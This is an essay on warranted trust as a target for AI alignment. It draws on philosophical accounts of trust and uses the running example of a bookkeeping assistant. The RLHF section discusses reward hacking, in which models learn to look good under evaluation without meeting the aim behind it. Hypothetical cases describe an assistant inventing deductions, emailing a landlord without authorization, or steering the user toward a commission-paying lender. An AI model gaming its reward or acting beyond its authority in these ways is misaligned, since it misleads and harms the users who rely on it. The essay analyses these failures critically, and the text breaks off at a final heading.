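# Warranted trust as a target for AI alignment

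## What trust, reliance and alignment targets are

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Any attempt at it faces the question "aligned to what?", which Großmann (2026) raises in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. One answer is that developers should build systems that people can rightly trust. Philosophers call this warranted trust.

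Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, includes a version of this aim. The company writes that people should be able to depend on an AI for information and advice, much as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that "human trust in AIs is suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on its vision for Claude, so the wording has some practical weight. Other texts often leave the word "trust" unexamined. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) criticises official texts that ask for AI "demonstrably worthy of trust" without analysing what it means for a person or a society to trust an AI.

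### Reliance and trust

Suppose the owner of a small shop lets an AI assistant keep her books and file her tax return. The assistant works from her invoices and bank statements, and she reads only a one-page summary. If the assistant claims a deduction that the law does not allow, she owes the unpaid tax and a penalty, and she may not find out for two years.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* uses the philosopher Richard Holton's account of reliance, in which a person relying on something to happen need only plan on it and work around the supposition that it will. The shop owner may have real doubts about the assistant and still rely on it when she orders stock with the money that the summary shows as left over after tax. People rely on alarm clocks in the same way. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what. One proposal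 is a readiness to feel betrayed, and not merely disappointed, when let down.

They agree more about vulnerability. A person who trusts accepts some risk that the other party will fail her, and leaves that party some room to act unsupervised. She can reduce the risk by checking, but past a certain point checking replaces trust. If the shop owner checks every entry against the receipts, she still relies on the assistant for a first draft but has little left to trust it with. The goal of having people trust AI systems is therefore in tension with the goal of having them watch those systems closely.

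The trustor is the one who trusts, here the shop owner, and the trustee is the one she trusts, here the assistant. Trust also involves a task, as in the usual formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin: A trusts B to do X. The shop owner trusts the assistant to file an accurate return, but she may not trust it to negotiate her lease, and she would be foolish to infer one from the other. So a claim that people trust some AI system is incomplete until it specifies which people, and to do what. Specifying X can be awkward even in this simple case. The shop owner may never have asked herself whether she trusts the assistant to file a correct return or to get her the smallest bill it can, and the developer may have assumed a different answer from hers.

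Declining to rely on something is also different from distrusting it. For example, an owner who does her own bookkeeping because she enjoys it is not judging the assistant.

### Trustworthiness, and three senses of "warranted"

Trust is the shop owner's attitude toward the assistant, while trustworthiness is the property of the assistant that makes it appropriate to trust it with the books. Either can change without the other. If an update breaks the assistant's handling of sales tax overnight, the owner still trusts it as much the next morning. If she loses trust in it after reading a newspaper story about another company's chatbot, the assistant is still just as trustworthy as before.

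*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) makes the same distinction between a subjective attitude and objective characteristics, and cites a study of children by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch in which the two did not match. Older children increasingly trusted voice assistants for facts and humans for personal information, but these preferences did not follow from how much the children thought either informant was in a position to know.

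The assistant's perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy it seems to the owner, which can rise for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the books. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research from two AI ethics conferences, cites Ferrario and Loi's 2022 argument that explanations attached to an AI's output can foster an unjustified belief that the AI is trustworthy. For example, an assistant that adds a neat paragraph of reasons to each entry may seem more trustworthy to the shop owner, whether or not the entries are right.

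When, then, is her trust warranted? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the word three senses.

- Trust is plausible if the conditions for it exist at all. Two people who feel nothing but antagonism for each other do not meet them. For the shop owner, the doubt is whether a piece of software is the sort of thing that she can trust, as opposed to use.
- Trust is justified if it is rational, for example because the trustor has good evidence.
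- Trust is well-grounded if the trustee is in fact trustworthy.

Justified trust can be misplaced. Suppose the shop owner compares the assistant's entries with her old accountant's for three months and finds no errors. She also reads favorable independent reviews before letting it file the return. But the assistant misapplies a rule about sales to foreign customers, and she takes her first foreign order in the fourth month. The return is wrong even though she took sensible precautions.

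Trust can also be correct by luck. The owner of the café next door picks the same assistant because he likes its friendly tone. He sells only to walk-in customers, so the foreign-sales rule never comes up, and the assistant is excellent for a business like his. His trust is correct, but he has no good reason for it. He would have trusted a bad assistant with the same tone just as much, which is why some researchers add that warranted trust must be caused by the trustee's trustworthiness.

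The two neighbours show why a developer who promises "warranted" trust has to specify the sense. If it means well-grounded trust, the developer mostly has to improve the assistant, in this case by fixing the foreign-sales rule. If it means justified trust, the owner needs evidence that bears on her own case, and much of that has to come from reviewers, auditors and the developer's disclosures. Anthropic asks for both, since it wants sources of information to be reliable and people's trust to be sensitive to that reliability. Changing the model alone cannot achieve both. *I Don't Know* (2026), a paper on AI answers that signal their own certainty, uses "appropriate trust" for a similar aim, which fails when people trust a system too much or too little.

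### What developers align AI with

In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) begin by noting that the word "alignment" describes a relation between two things, so anyone who uses it must say what is being aligned and which properties it should have. Those properties are the alignment target. Researchers already have conflicting targets. Some want AI to carry out tasks reliably, some want it not to worsen social ills, and some want to prevent a future system from taking control away from people. A technique that makes a model state fewer falsehoods improves its reliability, but it also makes the model more competent, so someone worried about takeover may not want it without specific countermeasures.

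The usual list of targets comes from Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), and Großmann still works from it in 2026. Gabriel objects to nearly everything on it. Here is the list applied to the shop owner.

1. Instructions: the assistant does what she tells it to do. She tells it to make her tax bill as small as possible, and it invents deductions. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that.
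2. Expressed intentions: the assistant does what she means. She meant the smallest lawful bill. But people can also intend foolish or harmful things, such as hiding the cash sales, and a system that works very fast cannot wait for someone to form an intention about each step.
3. Revealed preferences: the assistant does what her behaviour shows she prefers. She has filed late every year, so perhaps she prefers to file late. Many different sets of preferences would fit the same behaviour, and behaviour gives little information about situations that rarely arise. People also choose things that harm them, or want too little because they have grown used to having little.
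4. Informed preferences: the assistant does what she would want if she were rational and well informed. This removes mistakes, but a rational and well-informed tax cheat is still a cheat. It also requires somebody to decide how to correct the preferences that people actually show.
5. Interests: the assistant does what is objectively good for her. Undetected fraud might be good for her, and that does not entitle her to it.
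6. Values: the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Here the difficulty is whose values, and who gets to pick them.

Gabriel leans towards values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues against using preferences as the target. It notes that developers often infer what users want from their choices or clicks, and that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes keeping preferences as evidence about people's values but dropping them as the target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on value alignment for seldom trying to define values.

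*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the choice between obeying people and serving their interests to an old dispute about whether political representatives should vote as their constituents tell them or as they themselves judge best for those constituents. AI companies differ on this choice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI wanted its models to follow a chain of command made up of OpenAI's rules and instructions and those of developers and users, not to pursue the benefit of humanity independently. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and character, but sets a few absolute prohibitions and gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight. In *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant framed the disagreement as a choice of alignment target between a virtuous AI and a corrigible one, meaning one that lets the people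 responsible for it correct it or shut it down.

### From target to training signal

Developers have to turn any target into something that a training process can use, and a widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The assistant then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the common version that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, a penalty also limits how far the assistant can drift from a reference model. The signal throughout is approval, which raters give without seeing what happens when someone relies on an answer. For example, a rater comparing two answers about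 a tax deduction does not see how the tax office responds two years later.

The weak point of any such stand-in is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Gabriel gives the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI that had learned to maximise its score went round and round in circles, scoring heavily and never finishing the race. With language models the failure is harder to spot. Early in training a high reward does go with real quality, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but with further optimisation a model can learn to look good under evaluation without meeting the aim behind it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple formula for how this happens. Write the reward for an answer as

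r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, s is some feature that raters reward although it does not make the answer acceptable, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what matters. Take s to be a confident tone, and let α be 0.6. A careful answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 earns 0.62. A smooth but shakier answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 earns 0.72, and training favours it. (These numbers are invented; with them, the careful answer wins only if α is above 0.7.) Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed the effect in experiments in 2023. As they optimised harder against an imperfect reward model, performance under a stronger "gold-standard" reward model first rose and then fell.

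### Where trust differs from the usual targets

An AI can follow or serve instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, but trust describes how a person relates to the AI. Because the shop owner does the trusting, it is unclear what a developer would train the assistant to do if warranted trust were the target.

A developer might train an assistant to be trustworthy. This requires something only of the assistant, and it seems much like asking for alignment. Or the developer might train the assistant to make its owner trust it, which a friendly tone can do. Under Anthropic's formulation, the owner's attitude should match the facts about the assistant. It is not yet clear whether such a match can serve as a target, and the idea faces four objections.

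1. Nobody can trust an AI at all, only rely on it, so the target asks for something that cannot exist.
2. The definition is circular, because it explains warranted trust by the trustee's trustworthiness and then explains trustworthiness by when trust is appropriate.
3. The target rewards seeming trustworthy, because people's approval is easier to train on than the facts that would warrant their trust.
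4. The target adds nothing to ordinary alignment, because an AI that reliably did what it should would already deserve whatever trust people ought to place in it.

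## Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on

The shop owner relies on her AI assistant. Whether she can also trust it depends on what trust requires beyond reliance, and philosophers have offered about half a dozen answers. An assistant could easily meet some of these requirements but might never meet others, so a developer who promises trustworthiness needs to know which sense of trust they mean.

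Most of the accounts start from the idea that trusting someone means counting on them to be both competent and willing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the dispute as mostly about willingness. An alarm clock is never unwilling to ring, while a human accountant may know the tax code perfectly and still cut corners or steal. The assistant falls somewhere between the two, and people who disagree about whether she can trust it often disagree about where it falls.

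### Odds and incentives

The least demanding account of trust comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, whose definition is quoted in *Theoretical Foundations of Trust*. He defines trust as the subjective probability one agent assigns to another performing a particular action, before the first agent can monitor that action and whether or not he ever could. Suppose the shop owner puts the chance of a correct return at 97%, and that is high enough for her to hand over the invoices. By this definition she trusts the assistant, whatever the reason the return comes out right, so an AI can be trusted if she thinks it likely enough to do the task.

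A probability of harm can't distinguish trust from mere reliance, because it can stay the same after trust has gone. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier imagines shoppers who learn that somebody has deliberately poisoned food at the local shop. They keep buying there because they have to eat, and they may count on newly hired security guards to frighten off poisoners. With enough guards, the food might be as safe as before, but the shoppers now rely on other people's fear of the guards instead of trusting those people.

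Russell Hardin thought trustworthy people behave well out of self-interest. A trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue, so she takes on the other person's interests as part of her own, which Hardin called encapsulating them. An accountant who hopes for next year's fee, for example, has a reason to care whether this year's return is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which an employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. He has an incentive to keep them content and he behaves reliably, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

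The assistant has no fee to lose, unless a developer builds a similar incentive into its training. The company that sells it does, but the employer's case suggests that this incentive is limited. Wanting to keep the owner as a subscriber gives the company a reason to get right the things she would notice. She sees the size of her tax bill at once, while the penalty for a bad deduction arrives two years later, perhaps after she has switched to another product.

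### Goodwill

Baier's own answer is that trust relies on the other person's goodwill. As a first approximation, she describes trust as accepting that another person could bear us ill will, but not expecting them to. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his hours for their sake. Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticises most of the later literature for ignoring "let down". It is easier to imagine an AI assistant letting someone down, for example by making a mistake on a tax return, than betraying them.

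Critics of the goodwill account argue that relying on someone's goodwill seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them, and, as Richard Holton pointed out, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Karen Jones at first repaired the account by adding that the trustee should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. She also tried reading "goodwill" broadly, to include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling, but later gave up this reading because it made the word a "meaningless catchall".

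Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, because nobody put him in charge of the decor. An AI assistant that is trying to help does the same thing if it notices an expensive lease in the accounts and emails the landlord to renegotiate it without authorization.

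To qualify on this account, the assistant would need something like care for the owner or her affairs. If care requires feeling, nobody knows how to establish that a language model cares. If a stable disposition to look after her interests is enough, a developer can at least train the assistant to have one and look for evidence that it does. The developer must then also teach the assistant where its responsibilities end.

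### Holding someone responsible

Holton placed the condition for trust on the trustor rather than the trustee. On his account, a person who trusts takes a "participant stance", meaning that she treats the other as responsible for their actions and is ready to feel betrayed by them. Jones objected that feeling betrayed is out of place when someone fails by accident, so a readiness to feel it does not explain when it is justified. Katherine Hawley objected that her partner might come to rely on her to cook dinner every night, and treat her as a responsible person, without dinner becoming a matter of trust between them, and he might even know that she would hate it to become one.

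The shop owner can take this stance toward software. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, note that people who know they are not dealing with a moral agent often experience the relationship as one of trust anyway. The stance may not make sense, though. If she blames a human accountant, he can explain himself, pay her back, or lose his licence. The assistant can produce an apology in seconds, but it is unclear what the apology is worth. Blaming the assistant would seem to do no more than vent her frustration unless it changed something, such as how the assistant handles her next return.

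Margaret Urban Walker's version of the view gives emotion a smaller role. On her account, people who trust others expect them to act as they should, and do not merely predict what they will do. The trusted person can have almost any motive for acting that way, including pride in their role or fear of penalties, which makes the account easier for an AI to satisfy. But people also say that a clock ought to ring at seven, so thinking that an AI ought to do something may not be enough to distinguish trusting it from relying on it.

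### Commitments, and being counted on

Hawley thought the problem with the dinners was that she had no commitment to cook them. In her better-known example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, someone regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and a colleague comes to count on the leftovers. If one day there are none, the colleague goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint. On Hawley's account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Their motives do not matter, and the commitment can be implicit, unwelcome, or made to somebody else.

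Computer scientists have found this account the easiest to borrow, and Alon Jacovi and co-authors built their notion of a "contract" between users and an AI on it. It fits the bookkeeping case well. The promise of accurate returns on the product page is a commitment, and the owner can check whether the assistant keeps it. It is less clear whose commitment it is, since the assistant signed nothing. Hawley allows roles to confer commitments, so one could argue that anything installed as a bookkeeper takes on a bookkeeper's commitments, but the more natural reading is that the company made the promise and the software carries it out.

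Andrew Kirton found a case in which someone trusted others to break a commitment. A navy veteran recalled struggling in the water after his ship sank, while the officers sat fairly safely in lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman raises a different objection, that a trustee can do exactly what she was supposed to do and still betray the trust, for example if she does it only because somebody forces her. Suppose the assistant invents a deduction, but a separate program catches it and substitutes the lawful figure, so the owner gets a correct return. Hawley's test depends only on whether the assistant behaved in line with the commitment, so she would have to decide whether that program is part of the assistant. For Hinchman, something has gone wrong either way, and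 an owner who saw the log would probably agree.

The remaining account, which Jones came to favour and Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit also defend, is that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to come through. She may ultimately act from love, duty or conscientiousness, but the other person's reliance has to carry weight with her, so she has to know about it. Trust that the trusted person is unaware of is a counterexample, and Baier lists it among the ordinary varieties. People fall asleep on trains, for example, trusting neighbours who may never look up from their newspapers.

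This account is one of the easier ones to test on an AI, though it sounds demanding. The owner can give the assistant the same box of receipts twice, and add the second time that she will file the result without reading it. A responsive assistant should then take more care, or at least point out the entries it is unsure of. The philosophers would disagree about whether it was treating her reliance as a reason or only reacting to a sentence in the prompt.

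The accounts would send a developer in different directions:

| Account | The assistant qualifies if | The developer works on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Gambetta) | the owner thinks a correct return likely enough | reliability |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | it has a stake in the relationship that leads it to serve her interests | incentives |
| Goodwill (Baier) | it cares about her or her affairs | motives |
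| Participant stance (Holton) | it makes sense to hold it responsible | answerability |
| Commitment (Hawley) | it has a commitment to file correctly, and does | clear commitments that the assistant keeps |
| Responsiveness (Jones, McGeer and Pettit) | her counting on it makes a difference to what it does | responsiveness to reliance |

Improving an assistant on one row can make it worse on another. An assistant that takes extra care when someone mentions relying on it will presumably take less when nobody does, and most users never mention it. An assistant with strong goodwill toward the owner might be tempted to leave the cash sales off the tax return, which a commitment to filing lawful returns rules out. A few philosophers have concluded that there are several kinds of trust. Most still look for one account that covers every case, but they don't agree much on what it should be.

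### The case against trusting AI

Several of the accounts seem to rule out trusting AI, however well it performs. Juri Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) describes the standard philosophical model of trust as reliance plus some attitude that only makes sense toward an agent with advanced capacities, such as goodwill or the ability to make commitments. If an AI has none of these, a person who talks of trusting one is either speaking figuratively, as people do when they trust a car to start, or mistaken about what kind of thing it is. DeCamp and Tilburt (2019), writing about medicine, called applying trust to AI a "category error".

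A category error can be harmless, so critics who say that trusting AI is one have also had to explain why it would do harm. Mark Ryan, whom Viehoff quotes, argues that misplaced trust in AI can deceive people about what it can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it. Pepijn Al worries that people will come to think that developers share responsibility with the system, or have none when it fails. Joshua Hatherley, who wrote on the limits of trust in medical AI, is among those who suspect that the language of trust serves to make people feel warmly about the products. Joanna Bryson similarly objects that talk of trust draws attention away from monitoring and regulation, which would make trust unnecessary.

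Al also argues that trust is partly a way of coping with people's unavoidable dependence on one another, because a person who notices that others trust her may try harder to deserve it. The shop owner can get better work out of a nervous new employee by leaving him alone with the till. Al thinks that artefacts do not respond in this way, so trusting them would be pointless even if it were possible. The experiment with the receipts gives some reason to doubt this. If telling an assistant that someone depends on it makes its work more careful, then expressing trust has some of the effect that Al attributes only to people, though the cause may be quite different.

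Reliability might be the better aim even if none of these points about agency held and a developer could give the assistant a conscience. The owner would still need to tell the right entries from the wrong ones, because a conscientious assistant can misapply the foreign-sales rule as easily as an amoral one. A well-tested estimate of reliability next to each entry would help her more. Knowing someone's moral character is most useful when there is no track record. If the owner asks her sister to mind the shop for a day, she has no figures on her sister's shopkeeping, but she knows that her sister is honest and will do her best. A developer, however, can test bookkeeping software on thousands of old returns for which the correct answers exist. Calling that software "trustworthy" would either mean no more than "reliable" or suggest a moral quality that the software does not have and the owner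 does not need.

This seems right about software that does one job with known answers, but much less convincing about an assistant that also writes to the owner's suppliers and decides which of them to pay first. Most of that work has no archive of correct answers. The owner wants to know how the assistant will act in a situation nobody has tried, as she did with her sister, and anything in the assistant that worked like character would be good evidence of that.

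### Three replies

Someone defending trust in AI can object that the argument for excluding machines assumes what it sets out to prove. The definition of trustworthiness includes responsiveness, which means being moved by the fact that someone is counting on you, because competent people don't always use their competence. They get bored or busy, or take bribes. A machine that simply runs when switched on cannot hold back its abilities, so the requirement is unnecessary for it. Keeping the requirement anyway and then concluding that machines fail it is circular. Without it, trustworthiness is competence that holds up when conditions change, which a machine can have.

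The charge of circularity seems fair against anyone who merely stipulates that only humans can be trusted. But machines also need to meet some condition beyond competence. A model trained on approval may be able to give the careful answer and still give the confident one that raters prefer. Its performance then falls short of its ability, even though no one has bribed it.

Viehoff does not try to discover what trust really is. He treats it as a problem of conceptual engineering, in which one asks which concept it would be best to have. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they adopted a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. He compares the standard accounts with several that philosophers have built to cover things that are not agents:

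- Andrea Ferrario and co-authors define a simple form of trust as willingness to rely on something without gathering further information about whether it is up to the job. The shop owner trusts the assistant in this sense as long as she reads only the summary.
- For C. Thi Nguyen, to trust is to rely without questioning. People can trust a climbing rope, or the ground.
- Philip Nickel's account is more moral. The owner trusts the assistant when she gives it discretion over something she values and expects it to serve its purpose as it ought to. If it fails, she blames the designer.

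These definitions also have odd results. Kant's neighbours, who Baier says merely relied on him, would count as trusting him once they stopped thinking about their reliance. E. C. Gordon has described people who seem to trust someone while checking up on them, which is hard to reconcile with Ferrario's and Nguyen's definitions.

Viehoff concludes that the two sides are nearly even. He thinks a concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, fit the feelings people have when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Each side can meet all four requirements in its own terms. The feelings seem hardest for the broader concept to explain, since a machine cannot betray anyone. Viehoff replies that small breaches of trust between people do not feel like betrayal either, and that small and large breaches both involve a sudden reversal of expectations. A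 violinist whose bow fails during a concert experiences something similar.

The critics' warnings about responsibility therefore apply when people use "trust" in its broad sense but keep the associations of its narrow sense. For example, they may say they trust an assistant and half-consciously credit it with caring. Viehoff doubts that this happens much. He cites a 2020 finding by Malle and Ullman that people who are ready to assess AI agents for trustworthiness are not more likely to hold them fully morally responsible. That is a single result from before fluent assistants were common, and a newer one would be useful.

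Viehoff also argues that we can properly distrust only what we could trust. If trusting AI is a category error, so is distrusting it, and all the shop owner can do is stop using the product. Viehoff wants her to be able to do more, because large companies make this technology, their aims may differ from hers, and she may have little choice about using it. Anger and suspicion are useful in that position. He admits that the balance depends on how people would use the words, which is hard to predict. An opponent could answer that the owner is still free to distrust the company, and that the company is a better target for her anger.

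Manzini and colleagues take a third position, based on what the assistants are like. They grant that AI systems lack the motives and commitments of a full moral agent and so cannot literally betray anyone. But they also doubt that "reliance" describes the situation properly, because philosophers usually explain reliability as regular, predictable behaviour, and AI systems are often opaque and hard to predict. Uncertainty about the other party is part of why people need trust. An advanced assistant also has agency in a modest sense, in that it can carry out a long sequence of actions toward a goal, such as organising a birthday party, without anyone specifying each step. When they wrote in 2024, assistants that could do this well across many areas were still an expectation. People now use such assistants, so the argument applies to more existing systems.

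Manzini and colleagues argue that a user can misplace two kinds of trust in a tool of this kind. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that it is properly aligned with her values and interests, which they take to cover both holding to principles she finds acceptable and being well disposed toward her. Missing the foreign-sales rule is a failure of competence. An assistant that knows the rules but bends them because its training rewarded small tax bills has failed in alignment, and more knowledge of tax law would not fix it.

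Trust in an assistant's competence and trust in its alignment also go wrong for different reasons. Marketing and confident-sounding output lead people to overestimate competence, and users are least able to notice this in areas where they lack expertise, such as finance. People can also underestimate competence, for instance when they learned what an assistant could do before its last few updates. Beliefs about alignment come from friendliness and familiarity, and can also come from the assistant's role. Someone who asks it for medical advice, for example, may assume it is committed to her health as a doctor is.

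One can accept the distinction without accepting that "trust" is the right word for either half. Manzini and colleagues move rather quickly from uncertainty to trust. The weather is uncertain too, but people don't feel betrayed by it, as they can by someone they trust. Even so, the critics of trust in AI need the distinction as much as anyone, because an owner who merely relies on the assistant still relies on it both to be able to do the work and not to work toward something else.

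### Trusting the company instead

If the assistant signed nothing and cannot pay the penalty, perhaps the owner should place her trust in the people who built it. They have motives, they make promises, and she can sue them. Viehoff notes that the standard view also favors this answer. On that view, someone who feels betrayed by the engineer when her phone breaks trusted the engineer and only relied on the phone.

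Manzini and colleagues prefer to consider both the assistant and its developers. On their account, the assistant is trustworthy if it is both competent and aligned. This requires developers who are competent to build it and who have the motives and commitments to align it with the user, not only with their revenue. Their example of an assistant that isn't aligned is one that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. The shop owner's equivalent would be a bookkeeping assistant that steers her toward a lender who pays commission.

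A company may not be a fit object of trust either. Hawley, whose account suits promises so well, doubted that people can trust groups, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) accepts that her arguments place a burden of proof on defenders of group trust, and replies with an account that is also based on commitments. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) similarly favours commitment in politics, where much recent theory has favoured responsiveness. Companies publish commitments that outsiders can compare with their conduct. It is much harder to explain how a company with thousands of employees could be moved by the thought of one shopkeeper.

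The owner may not need to settle any of this. She has never met the developers and has no view of their characters. Manzini and colleagues describe a third attitude, which some philosophers call confidence: patients count on a hospital because of professional norms, certificates and laws, without knowing the motives of anyone who works there. On this view, when the other side's interests may conflict with one's own, the relationship should rest on such guarantees, which reduce the need for trust. Selling software to someone who cannot audit it seems to be a clear case.

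Still, trusting the developers can't fully replace trusting the assistant. There are often several developers, since one company may train the model and another turn it into a bookkeeping product, and the owner may have heard only of the second. A bigger problem is that AI systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend. The company could be honest, skilled and devoted to small shops, and its assistant could still have learned in training to favour whatever makes the summary look good. The owner would then be right to trust the company, but her tax return would be wrong. Alignment research aims to find out whether a developer's good intentions have made it into the system, and an owner who trusts only the developer still needs to know this.

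### If only reliance is possible

If the critics are right that nobody can trust an AI, then trust in the assistant is not even plausible, in the previous section's terms, and a developer who aims at it has an impossible goal. But much of the target could be restated in terms of reliance. People can rely on an AI with or without good evidence, and the AI may or may not be dependable. Anthropic's hope that people's trust in AI will respond to whether it is warranted would become a hope that they rely on AI when it is dependable and stop when it is not. The owner would hardly notice the difference when looking up facts.

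The new wording does put more weight on "dependable". If that meant only a good average score on past returns, it would leave out what Manzini and colleagues call alignment. The owner needs the assistant to be accurate without inventing deductions, favouring a lender or writing to her landlord, even in months that look nothing like the test data. A developer could correctly call all of this reliability, but using that word instead of trustworthiness would not make it much easier to deliver.

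Giving up trust would also remove one way of predicting behaviour. With people, as with the owner's sister, motive helps to predict what they will do in situations their record doesn't cover. If it is a mistake to look for anything similar in an AI, the owner can rely only on its record, the developers' understanding of how it works, and whatever checks surround it. She should then extend its duties slowly, starting with tasks where someone can catch a mistake before it reaches the tax office. If a trained disposition can help to predict an AI's behaviour as motive does a person's, she could reasonably move faster, but only with evidence that the AI has the disposition and that it holds when nobody is checking.

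## Whether the definition of warranted trust is circular

Warranted trust is trust that exists because the trustee is trustworthy, which suggests that a developer can earn it by making the assistant trustworthy. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly uses "trustworthy" in what it calls a thin sense, in which X is trustworthy for me if and only if I can trust X. In this sense, each term is defined by the other, so the definitions don't tell the developer what would earn warranted trust.

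How much this matters depends on the word "can". The café owner can trust an assistant because of its friendly tone, in the sense that nothing stops him. If that were enough, every product with a willing customer would be trustworthy. So "can" has to mean something like "can rightly", and the two definitions become:

1. The owner's trust is warranted just in case the assistant's trustworthiness brings it about.
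2. The assistant is trustworthy just in case the owner's trust in it would be warranted.

If an assistant invents deductions, someone who insists that it is trustworthy can still use the second definition to conclude that trust in it would be warranted, then use the first to defend that warrant by pointing to its trustworthiness. Someone who denies both claims is just as consistent. The definitions can't settle the disagreement because neither mentions the deductions.

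### When a circle does no harm

Many useful definitions are circular. A dictionary may define a parent as someone who has a child and a child as someone who has a parent, and a person who knows neither word can learn both by being shown a family. Red things can be defined as those that look red to people with normal sight in daylight. This definition uses "red" twice, but two people who disagree about whether a tomato is red can check by looking at it in daylight. In mathematics, the rule n! = n × (n − 1)! defines each factorial using another. It gives values only when combined with a second rule, 0! = 1, which supplies a starting value, so that 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

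The thin definition of trustworthiness is harmless in the same way as long as something else supplies the stopping point. In the encyclopedia it is a placeholder for a fuller account, which the rival theories of goodwill, commitment and responsiveness try to give. A philosopher may also be content to learn how two concepts are related. But a developer who has to choose between a version of an assistant that fixes the foreign-sales rule and one that adds a neat paragraph of reasons to every entry cannot use the thin definition to rank them. If the developer asks raters to prefer whichever answer "earns warranted trust", each rater will have to decide what makes trust warranted, perhaps by choosing whichever answer makes them feel more trusting.

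Trustworthiness also has a thick sense, in which it is a character trait. Nancy Nyquist Potter describes a fully trustworthy person as one who can be counted on, because of the sort of person she is, to take neither too much nor too little care of what others entrust to her. This avoids the circularity, since a person could have that trait even if nobody trusted her. To determine how much care is too much, Potter draws on the other virtues that the person has or ought to have, such as justice and compassion, so a developer would need an account of those as well. Karen Jones objects that trustworthiness can't be a virtue. If two people count on someone for incompatible things, she has to be untrustworthy to one of them, and nobody can be required to display a vice. An assistant that keeps the books for two business partners could easily face this conflict, for example if one asks it not to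 tell the other about his withdrawals.

### A contract as the stopping point

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start from something that mentions neither trust nor trustworthiness. Adapting Hawley's idea of commitment, they call it a contract. Their definitions, in order, are:

1. A contract C is some behaviour, stated or implied, that a user expects from an AI model in a given context.
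2. The model is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
3. A person trusts the model to C if she perceives it as trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust.
4. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could in theory change the model's capability to maintain C and her trust would change as a result.

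Each definition uses only terms introduced before it. The contract, C, is the base case, like 0! = 1 in the recursive definition of the factorial. If C is "apply the law on foreign sales correctly", an accountant can check the assistant's ability to do this without asking whether anyone trusts it, and the developer knows what to fix if the assistant fails.

The contract can be narrower than good overall performance. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that gets half its yes-or-no answers right, no better than tossing a coin. Suppose an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of loan applicants and usually wrong about another. A loan officer who knows this can trust the model on the first group, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%. The contract should also specify the context, because a medical classifier, for example, may do well on samples like those it trained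 on and badly on others.

Distrust can be warranted in the same way, as when the shop owner keeps foreign sales away from the assistant because it can't handle them. In the paper, this counts as a good outcome because she can go on using an imperfect tool for the work it can do.

The causal part of the definition departs from sociology. According to the paper, sociologists usually judge by the result, so a trustee was trustworthy if he did not betray the trust. This makes some human cases hard to judge, as when someone is able and willing to keep a promise but catches a cold on the day. Jacovi and colleagues think AI avoids the difficulty because a machine has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined, so they can look at what caused the trust instead of the outcome.

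### The polished interface

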